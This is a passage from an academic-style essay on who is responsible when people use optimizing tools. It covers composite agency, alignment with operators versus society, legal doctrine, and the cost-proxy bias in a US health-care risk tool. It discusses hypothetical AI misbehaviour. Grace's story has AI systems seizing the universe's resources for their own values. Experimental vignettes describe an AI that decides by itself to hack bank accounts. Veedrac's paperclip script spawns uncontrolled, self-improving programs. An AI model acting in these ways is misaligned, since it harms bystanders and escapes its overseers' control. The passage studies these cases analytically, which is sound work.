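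| | Adapts when its effects on the victim change (Kenton and colleagues) | Moves towards the victim's death despite disturbances (Flint) |
|---|---|---|
| Design program alone | No, it responds only to its score | No, it moves only towards a high score |
| Poisoner alone | Yes, but he can't redesign the molecule | Yes, but many obstacles would stop him |
| Poisoner and program | Yes, and they can redesign the molecule | Yes, and fewer obstacles would stop them |

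Flint thinks that questions such as which part of the pair is doing the optimizing often have no answer. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since people whose livers stop working earn nothing. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy are an optimizing system, and that the liver is necessary for it. But he thinks asking whether the liver is doing the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

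This reply seems to favour the composite view, because it rejects the demand to find one responsible part. But it also makes the composite hard to limit. The chemical supplier and the courier help the poisoner reach his target too, and Flint's definition gives no reason to include the program but exclude them. Kenton and colleagues make the related criticism that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

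Flint also discusses *retargetability*, or whether a tiny change can give a system a new target, which does distinguish the two members of the pair. If somebody secretly flipped a sign in the program's formula so that it searched for harmless molecules, the poisoner would notice that his compounds didn't work and correct the formula. If he instead decided he no longer wanted to poison anyone, nothing in the program would bring back the old target, so the pair's target is his.

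This argument depends on the person checking the results. If somebody flipped a sign in the hiring model and the employer never compared scores with later sales, the firm might keep hiring its worst applicants for years. The software would then determine the outcome, against the employer's wishes. Even so, the pair would have an unnoticed defect rather than an aim that conflicts with the employer's, since nobody in it wants bad salespeople.

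### Bob and his business software

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace argues that we often can't trace an outcome to a single party's values, which also supports the composite view. She uses "misuse" and "accident" in the narrow sense that depends on what people wanted, and adds "misalignment" for bad outcomes that the AI wanted and its creators did not.

Grace gives the example of Bob, who is considering whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. The system will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably doesn't hesitate, just as businesses use petrol vehicles even when people in the business expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future. In the end, the AI systems put all the resources in the universe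 into making a lot of 21st-century businesses succeed, which makes the future worthless.

The outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment. It also came about because people like Bob knowingly preferred it to a future in which their businesses did worse, which suggests misuse. The legislators and developers who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from an interplay of choices, that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and that this outcome required both his misuse and the AI's misalignment.

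A narrow optimizer can't take the AI's place in this argument. Suppose Bob is a landlord and the software only recommends rents. He earns more and his tenants pay more, but the software gains nothing because it has no desires. Grace's case was a bargain that gave each of two parties something it valued and left everyone else worse off. There is no such bargain between Bob and the software, since only Bob benefits.

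Her point about several parties still holds, but the remaining parties are all people. The vendor designed the software, other landlords signed up for it, and legislators allowed it, and they may have known and wanted different things. That is a reason to consider their choices as well as Bob's, but not to count his software among those who chose.

Her point about options also holds. In the original story, technology created an option that was better for Bob and worse for the rest of the world, and technology can do this without valuing anything. A landlord who would never have phoned his competitors to agree on rents might accept a software recommendation that has much the same effect. The software is then part of the reason he did something harmful, even though he, unlike the software, could have decided otherwise.

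### Serving the operator and harming everyone else

Calling the pair misaligned also raises the question of whom it is misaligned with. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if the goals it pursues are consistent with its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others. It has *social alignment* if the goals it pursues are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, although they acknowledge that these may be different people.

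They say a system pursues a goal if it is useful to describe it that way, and they apply this definition to image classifiers. A narrow optimizer's "goal" is just its target. On that reading, the distinction works well for tools.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds software to screen job applications and leaves out race because he doesn't want the results to be biased. The software uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are biased anyway. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment, because Ted got a result he was trying to avoid. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and doesn't change course when he finds out that it greatly increases political polarization. They call this a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it.

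The two kinds of alignment can come apart in the other direction too, as when a poisoner's software is so bad that it proposes only harmless molecules:

| Case | Does the tool serve its operator? | Does it serve the people it affects? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's antenna program | Yes | Yes |
| Mark's recommendation system | Yes | No |
| Ted's screening software | No | No |
| A poisoner's program that finds only harmless molecules | No | Yes |

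LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion using the economic concepts of a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, which carries it out. When both are people, each has their own values, and these can conflict. An AI system has no inherent values, only the objectives people programmed into it. It can still be misaligned in LaCroix's sense, because those objectives may poorly express what a principal wants, or because principals can't see what the system is doing. He counts the people affected by a system as possible principals, along with its developers and owners, so a system can also work almost perfectly for one group at another's expense.

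If a person and a tool are one agent, direct alignment is between two parts of that agent, like the coordination between someone's eyes and hands. The remaining question is whether the pair is misaligned with other people. Mark and his recommendation system can reasonably be called misaligned with the users because Mark continues to pursue engagement at their expense, but for the same reason Mark is already misaligned with them when considered on his own.

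Ted's case is a problem for the composite view. He and his software treat some applicants unfairly, but Ted was trying to avoid bias and the software wasn't trying to do anything, so the pair has no goal that conflicts with the applicants' goals. The pair could count as misaligned only if harmful results were enough for misalignment, and by that standard a badly built bridge would be misaligned too. The label would also hide the most useful difference between Ted and Mark, which is that Ted would presumably fix his software if somebody told him about the bias, whereas Mark already knows about the polarization.

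### One perpetrator or a new actor

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm through something or someone else. In an English case of 1840, Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead and gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, saying it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave some to the baby, who died. The judges treated this as if Michael had given the poison with her own hand. Lawyers call the child an *innocent agent*. The Model Penal Code similarly holds people accountable if they cause an innocent or irresponsible person to do the act, provided they have the state of mind the offence requires.

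If the law treats a child who gives the poison as only an instrument, a program that proposes a molecule can hardly be more than that, since the child, unlike the program, could have chosen to leave the bottle alone. So on the legal view the poisoner is the only perpetrator, and the software is a tool, like the bottle. The case is also a reason not to put too much weight on the exact route by which a harm occurs, because Michael had not planned for the boy to give the poison.

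The legal rule is less helpful when nobody has a guilty mind. It would not make Ted a perpetrator of deliberate discrimination, and it would not assign any guilt to the software either. The law then relies instead on standards such as reasonable care.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour took almost the opposite view. In the 1990s he discussed the American dispute over whether guns kill people or people kill people. He rejected both slogans, the first for implying that a gun can turn a decent citizen into a killer, and the second for implying that a gun adds nothing to what the person already wanted. He argued that a person holding a gun is a new actor, because each has changed the other. Someone who meant only to hurt an enemy may, with a gun in hand, decide to kill. On this view, the person and the gun share responsibility for the act.

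Part of this disagreement is about words. Latour counted anything that affects what happens as a participant in an action, whether or not it has intentions. A criminal court has to decide whom to convict, and it could accept everything he said about how guns affect people and still convict only the person.

The other part is the factual question of whether tools change what their users want. There is no sign that software changed the poisoner's aims, since he wanted a death from the start. Organizations are a better example for Latour, since Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists may drop a target that is too hard to predict. An employer who began by looking for good colleagues could end up looking for high predicted sales because of the tool's limits. A description of the employer's original intentions would miss that change.

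Even then, the employer is the one who now pursues sales. Salaries, habits and friends also change what people want, and we don't usually say that a man and his salary committed a crime together. Latour gives a good reason to investigate how a tool influences its users, but we can do that without treating the tool as half of an agent.

### What naming the pair adds

Treating the person and the optimizer as one agent is most useful for estimating danger. Without the program, the poisoner might never find a suitable compound, and the program is harmless on a careful chemist's computer. An official who assessed them separately could reasonably decide that neither needed much attention. Assessing them together would also give the official a reason to separate them, for example by restricting access to the program. This is worthwhile because the pair can adapt and get past obstacles better than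 either could alone.

This view adds much less when the operator is an organization. "The hospital" already refers to managers, nurses, procedures and equipment, including the score used to decide which patients get a phone call, so saying that the hospital overlooked newcomers already describes people and software acting together. Separating the parts is usually harder, because someone who wants to change the hospital has to find out which managers read the warning and who could have replaced the score.

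Blaming the pair adds nothing to blaming the person, and it may do some harm, because a defendant would be glad to share responsibility with a program that can't be punished. The person's goal also outlasts the pair, which matters for deciding which of the two is misaligned. If a vendor cuts off the poisoner's access to its software, the composite agent no longer exists, but the poisoner still wants his rival dead and may be looking for another program.

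## Whether the person chose the harmful means or the search found them

All four positions hold the poisoner responsible because he asked for a poison, which makes him the misaligned agent. They disagree more when someone asks for something harmless and the search finds a harmful way to get it. In that case, nobody intended the harm. Someone who sorts every harm into intent or error would call it an accident, while someone who treats the person and the optimizer as one agent could say that the pair did what neither would have done alone. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know how much of the harm the request already specified.

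### A script for getting paperclips

In the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac (2022) argues that a system can cause harm without wanting anything. Veedrac imagines a text-prediction model that is very good at answering questions but has no wishes, keeps no memory between runs, and can't do more planning than a person could in about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a short program. If someone ran it, the program would request a list of ideas from the model, then request code for carrying out each idea, and run all the code.

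In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, ordered far too many paperclips, or generated code that began to coordinate and improve the rest, until a swarm of programs was pursuing paperclips with nobody in control.

The model doesn't need a hidden motive in this story, because it returned the program only as a good answer to the question. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that good answers tend to involve agents because agents are effective, which is also the main reason they are dangerous. In another version, the user only follows the model's advice on building a paperclip factory. The advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology, and the user ends up owning a machine that could kill everybody if somebody sent it the wrong instructions.

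In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader objected to the idea that agency is independent of "optimization power", roughly the ability to find very good solutions. The reader argued that a system carrying out a plan has to keep thinking as it goes, so in practice the ability to act well and the ability to find good solutions come together. Veedrac replied that the imagined system does produce its actions one step at a time, but that thinking of a good next step is still different from taking it. Veedrac had told another reader that agency is mostly a way of using power and not a source of it, so being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous, for example.

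*Agents are dangerous* gives a further reason to think that agency matters. An agent can give itself more optimization power, and what it can optimize is limited only by what it knows about the world. This is a good objection for advanced AI but a weak one for an antenna program, which can't acquire more computers or decide to work on something else. With a narrow optimizer, the ability to find a design is separate from the ability to act on it, because the software does the first and a person does the second.

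But Veedrac doesn't think narrow optimizers are very dangerous. Computing a square root or making a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram is safe, in Veedrac's view, because each has so few possible results. A search becomes dangerous when its domain is wide enough to include dangerous things.

Width is a rough guide, but what a domain contains, and whether the search is likely to reach the harmful parts, matter more. The drug-design software that Ekins and Urbina turned towards toxicity works in a single domain, but that domain contains nerve agents.

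Another commenter suggested why optimizing for an innocent target might cause harm. Human life depends on many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, staying within narrow ranges, and pushing one quantity to an extreme usually moves others out of their normal range too. Veedrac agreed and gave the example of a baseball made to travel as fast as physically possible, which would also produce extreme radiation. If this is right, an innocent target becomes more dangerous the harder a search optimizes for it, because the designs with the most extreme scores are also the most likely to be strange in ways that nobody specified.

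### A generator that could become a bomb

John Wentworth describes a more concrete case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks GPT-N, an imaginary successor to OpenAI's text models, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he publishes the plans, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It can, and he would have learned this from GPT-N if he had asked. Now anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home, and nobody can withdraw the plans.

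Wentworth concludes that AI that only responds to requests is like a table saw, safe only if its users are careful. Everyone can see how a saw might injure them, but people want powerful AI mainly for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to notice the dangers. He therefore wants designers to deal with safety in advance, when a mistake can be made only once, rather than leave it to users, who can make one every time they use the system. If, for example, users overlook a serious danger in one request out of a hundred, the chance that they miss at least one in 500 requests is more than 99 per cent.

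One commenter doubted that the risk would build up like this, because people learn. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn what causes accidents. If people made a hundred risky requests in the first year and half as many each year after that, the total would never reach two hundred. But even that many could be too many if a single mistake lets anyone build a nuclear weapon.

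Another commenter thought the story was not about misalignment, because GPT-N did what its user wanted and the disaster would come from people misusing a technology that had become available to everybody. That fairly describes whoever builds the first bomb, but not the man who wanted to heat his house. Limiting access to well-meaning people, the usual remedy for misuse, would not have stopped him. As someone pointed out in reply, even if only a small, well-meaning group could use GPT-N, one of its members might request a generator and not think to ask about bombs.

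GPT-N can answer questions about anything, so it is not a narrow optimizer. Software that only searched for reactor designs with high output and low cost would be worse in one respect, because it could not have answered the question about bombs even if somebody had asked. The user would have needed a different program or a weapons expert. But people who use specialized design software usually know the field. NASA's engineers knew what could go wrong with an antenna, and they tested theirs before launch.

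The scenario leaves open whether the user unknowingly asked for a bomb. Perhaps every cheap garage reactor can be made to explode, in which case no search could have given him a safe one. Or perhaps most are safe and the software happened to return one that isn't.

### How much the search selected

To see the difference between these possibilities, suppose there are 2^30 possible designs (about a billion), and 2^20 of them (about a million) meet the target. We can measure selection in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of remaining designs. The target cuts the number from 2^30 to 2^20, which is 10 bits. The search then picks one of those 2^20 designs, which is another 20 bits.

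| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the target | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Selection by the search | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Harmful share of the designs that meet the target | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the search returns a harmful design | 100% | 90% |

The search does two thirds of the selecting in both cases, but it doesn't deserve most of the responsibility in both, because it made harm more likely only in case B. In case A, every qualifying design was harmful, so none of the many details the search settled affected whether the person got a harmful one. In case B, a design picked at random would have had a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, and the search raised that to nine in ten.

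So we can tell where the harm came from using the share of harmful designs among those that meet the target, but not from the number of bits. One simple measure is the chance that the search returns a harmful design, divided by that share. It is 1 in case A, so the search added nothing to the danger. In case B it is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900.

The drug-design exercise was close to case A, provided that the software's predictions of toxicity were right. The fusion generator could belong to either case, and so could a trained prediction model. For example, many settings of a hiring model's internal numbers might predict sales about equally well. If nearly all of them penalize applicants who took time off to raise children, the problem is the choice of sales as a target. If only a few do, and training happened to arrive at one of those, the employer could keep the target and train the model again.

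Case B is less contrived than it may look, because even a search without goals of its own favors high-scoring designs, and so can return harmful ones more often than random selection would. Suppose the user needs a generator that produces a certain amount of power, but the scoring formula keeps rewarding designs that pack more power into less space. The top-scoring designs could then be the ones that make the best bombs. NASA's engineers limited this kind of pull towards extremes when they stopped rewarding reductions in reflected power beyond a certain point.

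A commenter on Wentworth's scenario gave another example of a skewed search. Suppose that any easy fusion design could become a bomb, and that 99 per cent of the people who invented one would realize this and say nothing, while the other 1 per cent would publish. A model trained to imitate human writing would then produce the article a careless inventor would write, because the careful inventors would have published nothing for it to imitate.

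The harmful share is difficult to use partly because it depends on how demanding the target is. Suppose that in case B the search always picks from the 1,024 highest-scoring designs, and 922 of these are harmful. If the user had asked for a design in that top group, the target would have supplied 20 bits of selection and the search only 10, and the harmful share among qualifying designs would have been 90 per cent. The software and its output would be the same, but most of the danger would now come from the request. This seems right, because somebody who insists on the best score is asking for something more extreme than somebody who wants a design that is good enough.

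Measuring the share can also be hard. One could draw qualifying designs at random and test each for harm. If the true share is 0.1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful designs about 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about 5 per cent of the time. Only one design in 1,024 qualifies, so finding 3,000 at random means checking about three million, which is feasible for software that can score designs quickly. Testing for harm is harder, because nobody would have tested the generators for their potential as bombs unless they had already thought of the danger, in which case they could have asked about it.

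Finally, the share shows where a harm came from but not what anybody knew. A person in case A may not know that every qualifying design is harmful, while a person in case B may see that the design is harmful and use it anyway. The person in case B has then chosen the harmful means, just as if they had asked for it at the start, even though the search found it. Saying that the software came up with the idea is a good excuse only if the danger was hard to see, as it was for the man with the generator.

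### Vague requests

People may also leave the means open on purpose. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, describe earlier experiments in which people could lie for money, either by themselves or by delegating the decision to an AI system. People were more dishonest when they delegated, and those who set a goal or chose training data for the system were more dishonest than those who had to write explicit rules. Leib and colleagues' explanation is that a goal leaves the details ambiguous, which makes it easier for people to justify what they are doing.

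Users of narrow optimizers can justify themselves in the same way. A landlord who would be ashamed to write "charge more than the market will bear" can ask for higher revenue instead, and may be happy not to know how the software achieves it. An innocent target is only weak evidence of an innocent purpose, because the landlord can choose it with a good idea of what the software will do to reach it. As with the employer who chose sales figures, a better test is whether the person would accept a harmless way of reaching the target.

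### When an AI decides to rob a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments on how people assign blame when a person sets the goal and an AI system chooses the means, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. The participants were from Britain and the United States, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. Each read a short story about a man named Henry Brown, who uses a powerful general-purpose AI system. In every version, hundreds of bank accounts are hacked and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

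Participants rated Brown and the AI, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, which is a version of the but-for test.

The second experiment varied who chose what, and a little over 50 people read each version. In one, Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another, he only tells it to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the accounts. In a third, he asks for nothing. He mentions that he would like to raise funds for a political campaign, and the AI, having come to value influence, decides to get money and to steal it. A third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The average ratings were:

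| Version | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown sets only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| Roles swapped: the AI sets the goal and the means | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Roles swapped: the AI sets only the goal | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

In the first three versions, most of the change in blame came when the AI, rather than Brown, chose the means. Brown's average blame fell from 87 to 50, and the AI's rose from 47 to 74. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that ordinary people care a good deal about whether the person chose the harmful means.

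The but-for ratings don't explain the pattern. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to do anything else. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings in their own words, they most often mentioned intent or foresight (26 per cent of responses), then autonomy (20 per cent) and broken norms (18 per cent).

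The wording of the stories may have contributed too. The version in which Brown orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user". The version in which he sets only the goal omits that description and says that he "didn't specifically ask" for a crime and that the AI "took the initiative". Participants were therefore responding partly to a description of Brown's character and partly to a strong hint about whose idea the crime was.

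Swapping the roles showed that participants judged the human more harshly than the AI for the same conduct. For deciding to hack the accounts after a vague instruction, the AI received an average blame score of 74 and Brown received 94. For giving the instruction to make money quickly, Brown received 50 and the AI 26. If participants had thought of the AI as an agent just like a person, the two scores in each pair should have been about equal.

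### Adding the developer

A fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the company had found in tests that its system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where he sets only the goal, the company had not tested the system properly.

| Version | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
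|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and the means, and the developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown sets only the goal, and the developer didn't test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and the difference between 78 and 82 was not significant, although criminal law treats recklessness as worse than negligence. Participants did recognize the difference in knowledge, rating the developer's ability to foresee the losses at 81 in the first version and 62 in the second, but this didn't lead them to blame the developer more. The two versions aren't fully comparable, however, because only the first has a malicious Brown to take some of the blame.

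When Brown set only the goal, he also received less blame if the story included the developer. His average blame was 50 without the developer and 36 with the developer, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. This is surprising because Brown is more at fault in the new story, where he leaves the AI unsupervised while he shops for groceries. But the two figures come from separate experiments, whose participants were 38 and 46 years old on average, so the developer may not account for all of the difference.

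Some writers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous system does. Carro and Lagnado point out that their participants left no such gap, because they still blamed the developer when the AI had chosen the means.

These results don't apply directly to narrow optimizers, because the AI in the stories chooses to commit a crime, breaks into the bank and moves the money, whereas a design program only returns a design. The fifth experiment gives a hint of how much this matters. It divided the AI into a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. When Brown had set only the goal, the tool received more blame (79) than the language model (70), and Brown received 28. The experiments didn't test narrow optimizers, but if people put extra weight on whoever carries out the harmful act, they would probably judge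 the user of one more severely than they judged Brown, because that user acts on the output himself.

Average ratings also cannot settle who is responsible. In the version where Brown only mentioned his political plans and asked for nothing, participants still rated his blame at 49 out of 100 on average, which is hard to justify. Their opinions still matter because courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused an injury, and in some countries jurors make that decision.

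### Tools that only advise

Experiments on advice are closer to how narrow optimizers are usually used. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared AI and purely mechanical systems that warn drivers of danger. People held the AI system partly responsible for an accident, along with the driver, but not the mechanical one, even though they regarded both as mere tools. If this applies more widely, landlords might escape some blame for high rents just because the vendor describes its pricing formula as AI.

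*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments, with 200 people each, about decisions on whether to grant a defendant bail. The experiments covered eight notions of responsibility. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar extent for the same task, and saw them as similarly responsible for causing the outcome. But they assigned humans more responsibility of the kinds that concern the present and the future. Participants expected both humans and AI systems to justify themselves, whether the human or AI made the decision or only advised on it.

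Leib and colleagues used real money to test whether people would punish someone for following a tool's advice, which neither of these experiments looked at. Some participants made a selfish or a generous choice after reading advice from an AI system, advice from a human, or no advice at all. Others then decided whether to give up some of their own money to punish them. They punished selfish choices less when the advice had encouraged selfishness than when there was no advice, and more when it had encouraged generosity. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI system made no difference to the punishment, although participants saw people who followed selfish advice from an AI system as more responsible than those who followed it from a human.

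So people treat bad advice as a partial excuse, to about the same degree whoever or whatever gave it. But the people in this experiment could see that the advice was selfish. Similarly, a landlord who accepts a surprisingly high recommended rent can see the number and decide to charge less. The man who built the fusion generator was in a different position because he could see only that the generator worked.

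## Whether a tool that meets its target has worked as intended

The man who built the fusion generator got what he asked for from the software. If a neighbour used the plans to build a bomb, the man could say that his own part in it was an accident and also that the software had worked as intended. These statements seem to conflict, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Both can be true only if "intended" has more than one meaning.

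### Three readings of "intended"

A tool can behave as intended in three senses. It can meet its *specification*, which for a narrow optimizer means maximizing, minimizing or predicting its target as well as the developer promised. It can serve the *operator's purpose*, which is the reason for having the tool. It can also serve the *interests of the people affected*. NASA's antenna software did all three. A hiring model that predicts sales accurately might still select people nobody can work with and reject parents who would have been excellent employees. It would then meet its specification but serve neither the employer nor the applicants.

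Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't choose between these readings, but they mention "accidental algorithmic bias". That phrase makes little sense if only the specification counts, because a biased model may predict its target very well, as the software in one well-documented case did.

### A health-care tool that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Unusually for outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients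 at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

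At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

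Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was that costs reflected illness differently in the two groups. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

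| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The three models were similarly good at finding expensive and sick patients, but the proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Someone who compared the models only on overall accuracy could easily have missed this difference.

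Doctors had the final say for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and the difference is not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

### The same harm in different categories

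If "intended" refers to the specification, the harm was not an accident, because the tool was supposed to predict costs and did. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to deprive Black patients of care, so the harm wasn't misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense either.

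The operator's purpose is harder to establish. If health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, the tool failed and the harm was an accident. The maker could reply that the programme was also meant to save money, and that patients with high future costs might benefit most from it. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this choice of target was reasonable. But they point out that such programmes don't reduce overall spending. The programmes mainly prevent emergencies that lead to very expensive care, and the model trained on avoidable costs predicted those costs better than the model trained on total costs. So even an operator who wanted only to save money had a reason to doubt the target.

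The same model would work as intended for an insurer setting next year's budget, because the insurer would need a forecast of total spending and the model would provide one. Whether a tool works as intended therefore depends on what it is used for, and a model that is suitable for budgeting can still fail when used to make clinical decisions.

If working as intended means serving the interests of the people affected, the tool failed the sick Black patients it ranked too low but worked for the healthier white patients who would have lost their places under a fairer ranking.

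| What "intended" refers to | Did the tool behave as intended? | Was the harm an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting costs | Yes | No |
| The operator's wish to find the sickest patients | No | Yes |
| The operator's wish to forecast spending | Yes | No |
| The interests of sick Black patients with low scores | No | Yes |
| The interests of white patients who would lose their places | Yes | No |

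The operator's purpose is a better guide to whether a harm is an accident than the interests of the people affected. Victims never want to be harmed, so judging by their interests would make even a successful poisoning an accident. An operator also has a reason to fix a tool that defeats their purpose. The interests of those affected are still useful for identifying whom a tool has failed, which the operator may not notice.

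After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's maker, the company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The company's help in reducing the disparity is some evidence that it had not intended it, although it may have helped because it expected bad publicity.

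### What unequal access to care contributed

The link between race and cost predates the software. Even insured patients can have trouble getting to a clinic or finding child care. Many Black patients trust the health system less, and studies have found that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, significantly more of them took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Kusner and Loftus (2020) observe in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that treatment people can't get costs little by definition, so barriers like these reduce what health systems spend on Black patients without making the patients any healthier.

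Unequal access and the choice of target both count as causes under the but-for test. If equally sick patients had received equal care, they would have cost about the same, and the tool would probably have ranked them fairly. If the maker had chosen a measure of illness as the target, the gap would have been much smaller despite the unequal access.

The harm was not structural on the strict definition, which requires that a risk stay about the same if one party changed its behaviour. One company removed most of the measured bias by changing the tool's target, even though no software company can make access to care equal. A hospital had less power to reduce the bias. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs, so a hospital that rejected this tool might well have bought another with the same flaw.

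Unequal access to care also limits what a better target can achieve. The count of chronic conditions comes from medical records, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warn in *Against Predictive Optimization* that health records underrepresent patients who hesitate to visit a hospital or can't afford to. The true difference in health at a given score may therefore have been larger than Obermeyer and colleagues could measure.

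### After the 2019 study

Obermeyer and colleagues planned to keep working with the maker, without pay, and hoped that a later version of the tool would use better measures of health. It is unclear how far this work went. Wang and colleagues identify the tool as Optum's ImpactPro and list it among tools still in use when they wrote. But they took its target from the 2019 study, so their paper doesn't establish whether Optum had changed the target. A later analysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describes tools for this purpose as often designed to predict future spending.

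The study has had a clearer effect on how researchers check such models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for what patients need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to find the least biased one in the health-care example.

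A health system that now buys a cost-based tool to find its sickest patients can easily learn about the disparity. The disparity would then be closer to Krueger's "known side-effect" than to an accident, and the buyer might be legally at fault.

### Predictions that come true by doing harm

Predicting costs was a mistake because costs were a bad proxy for need. But a model can do harm even if it accurately predicts the outcome people care about, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

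They describe a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will live another six months, and it treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because those tumours are more dangerous, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The patients whom treatment would have helped therefore die sooner, much as the model predicted.

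An example with invented numbers shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose it treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 80 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. The model therefore predicts survival rates of 80 and 40 per cent. Treatment makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but when the centre stops treating the fast group, only 20 in 100 survive.

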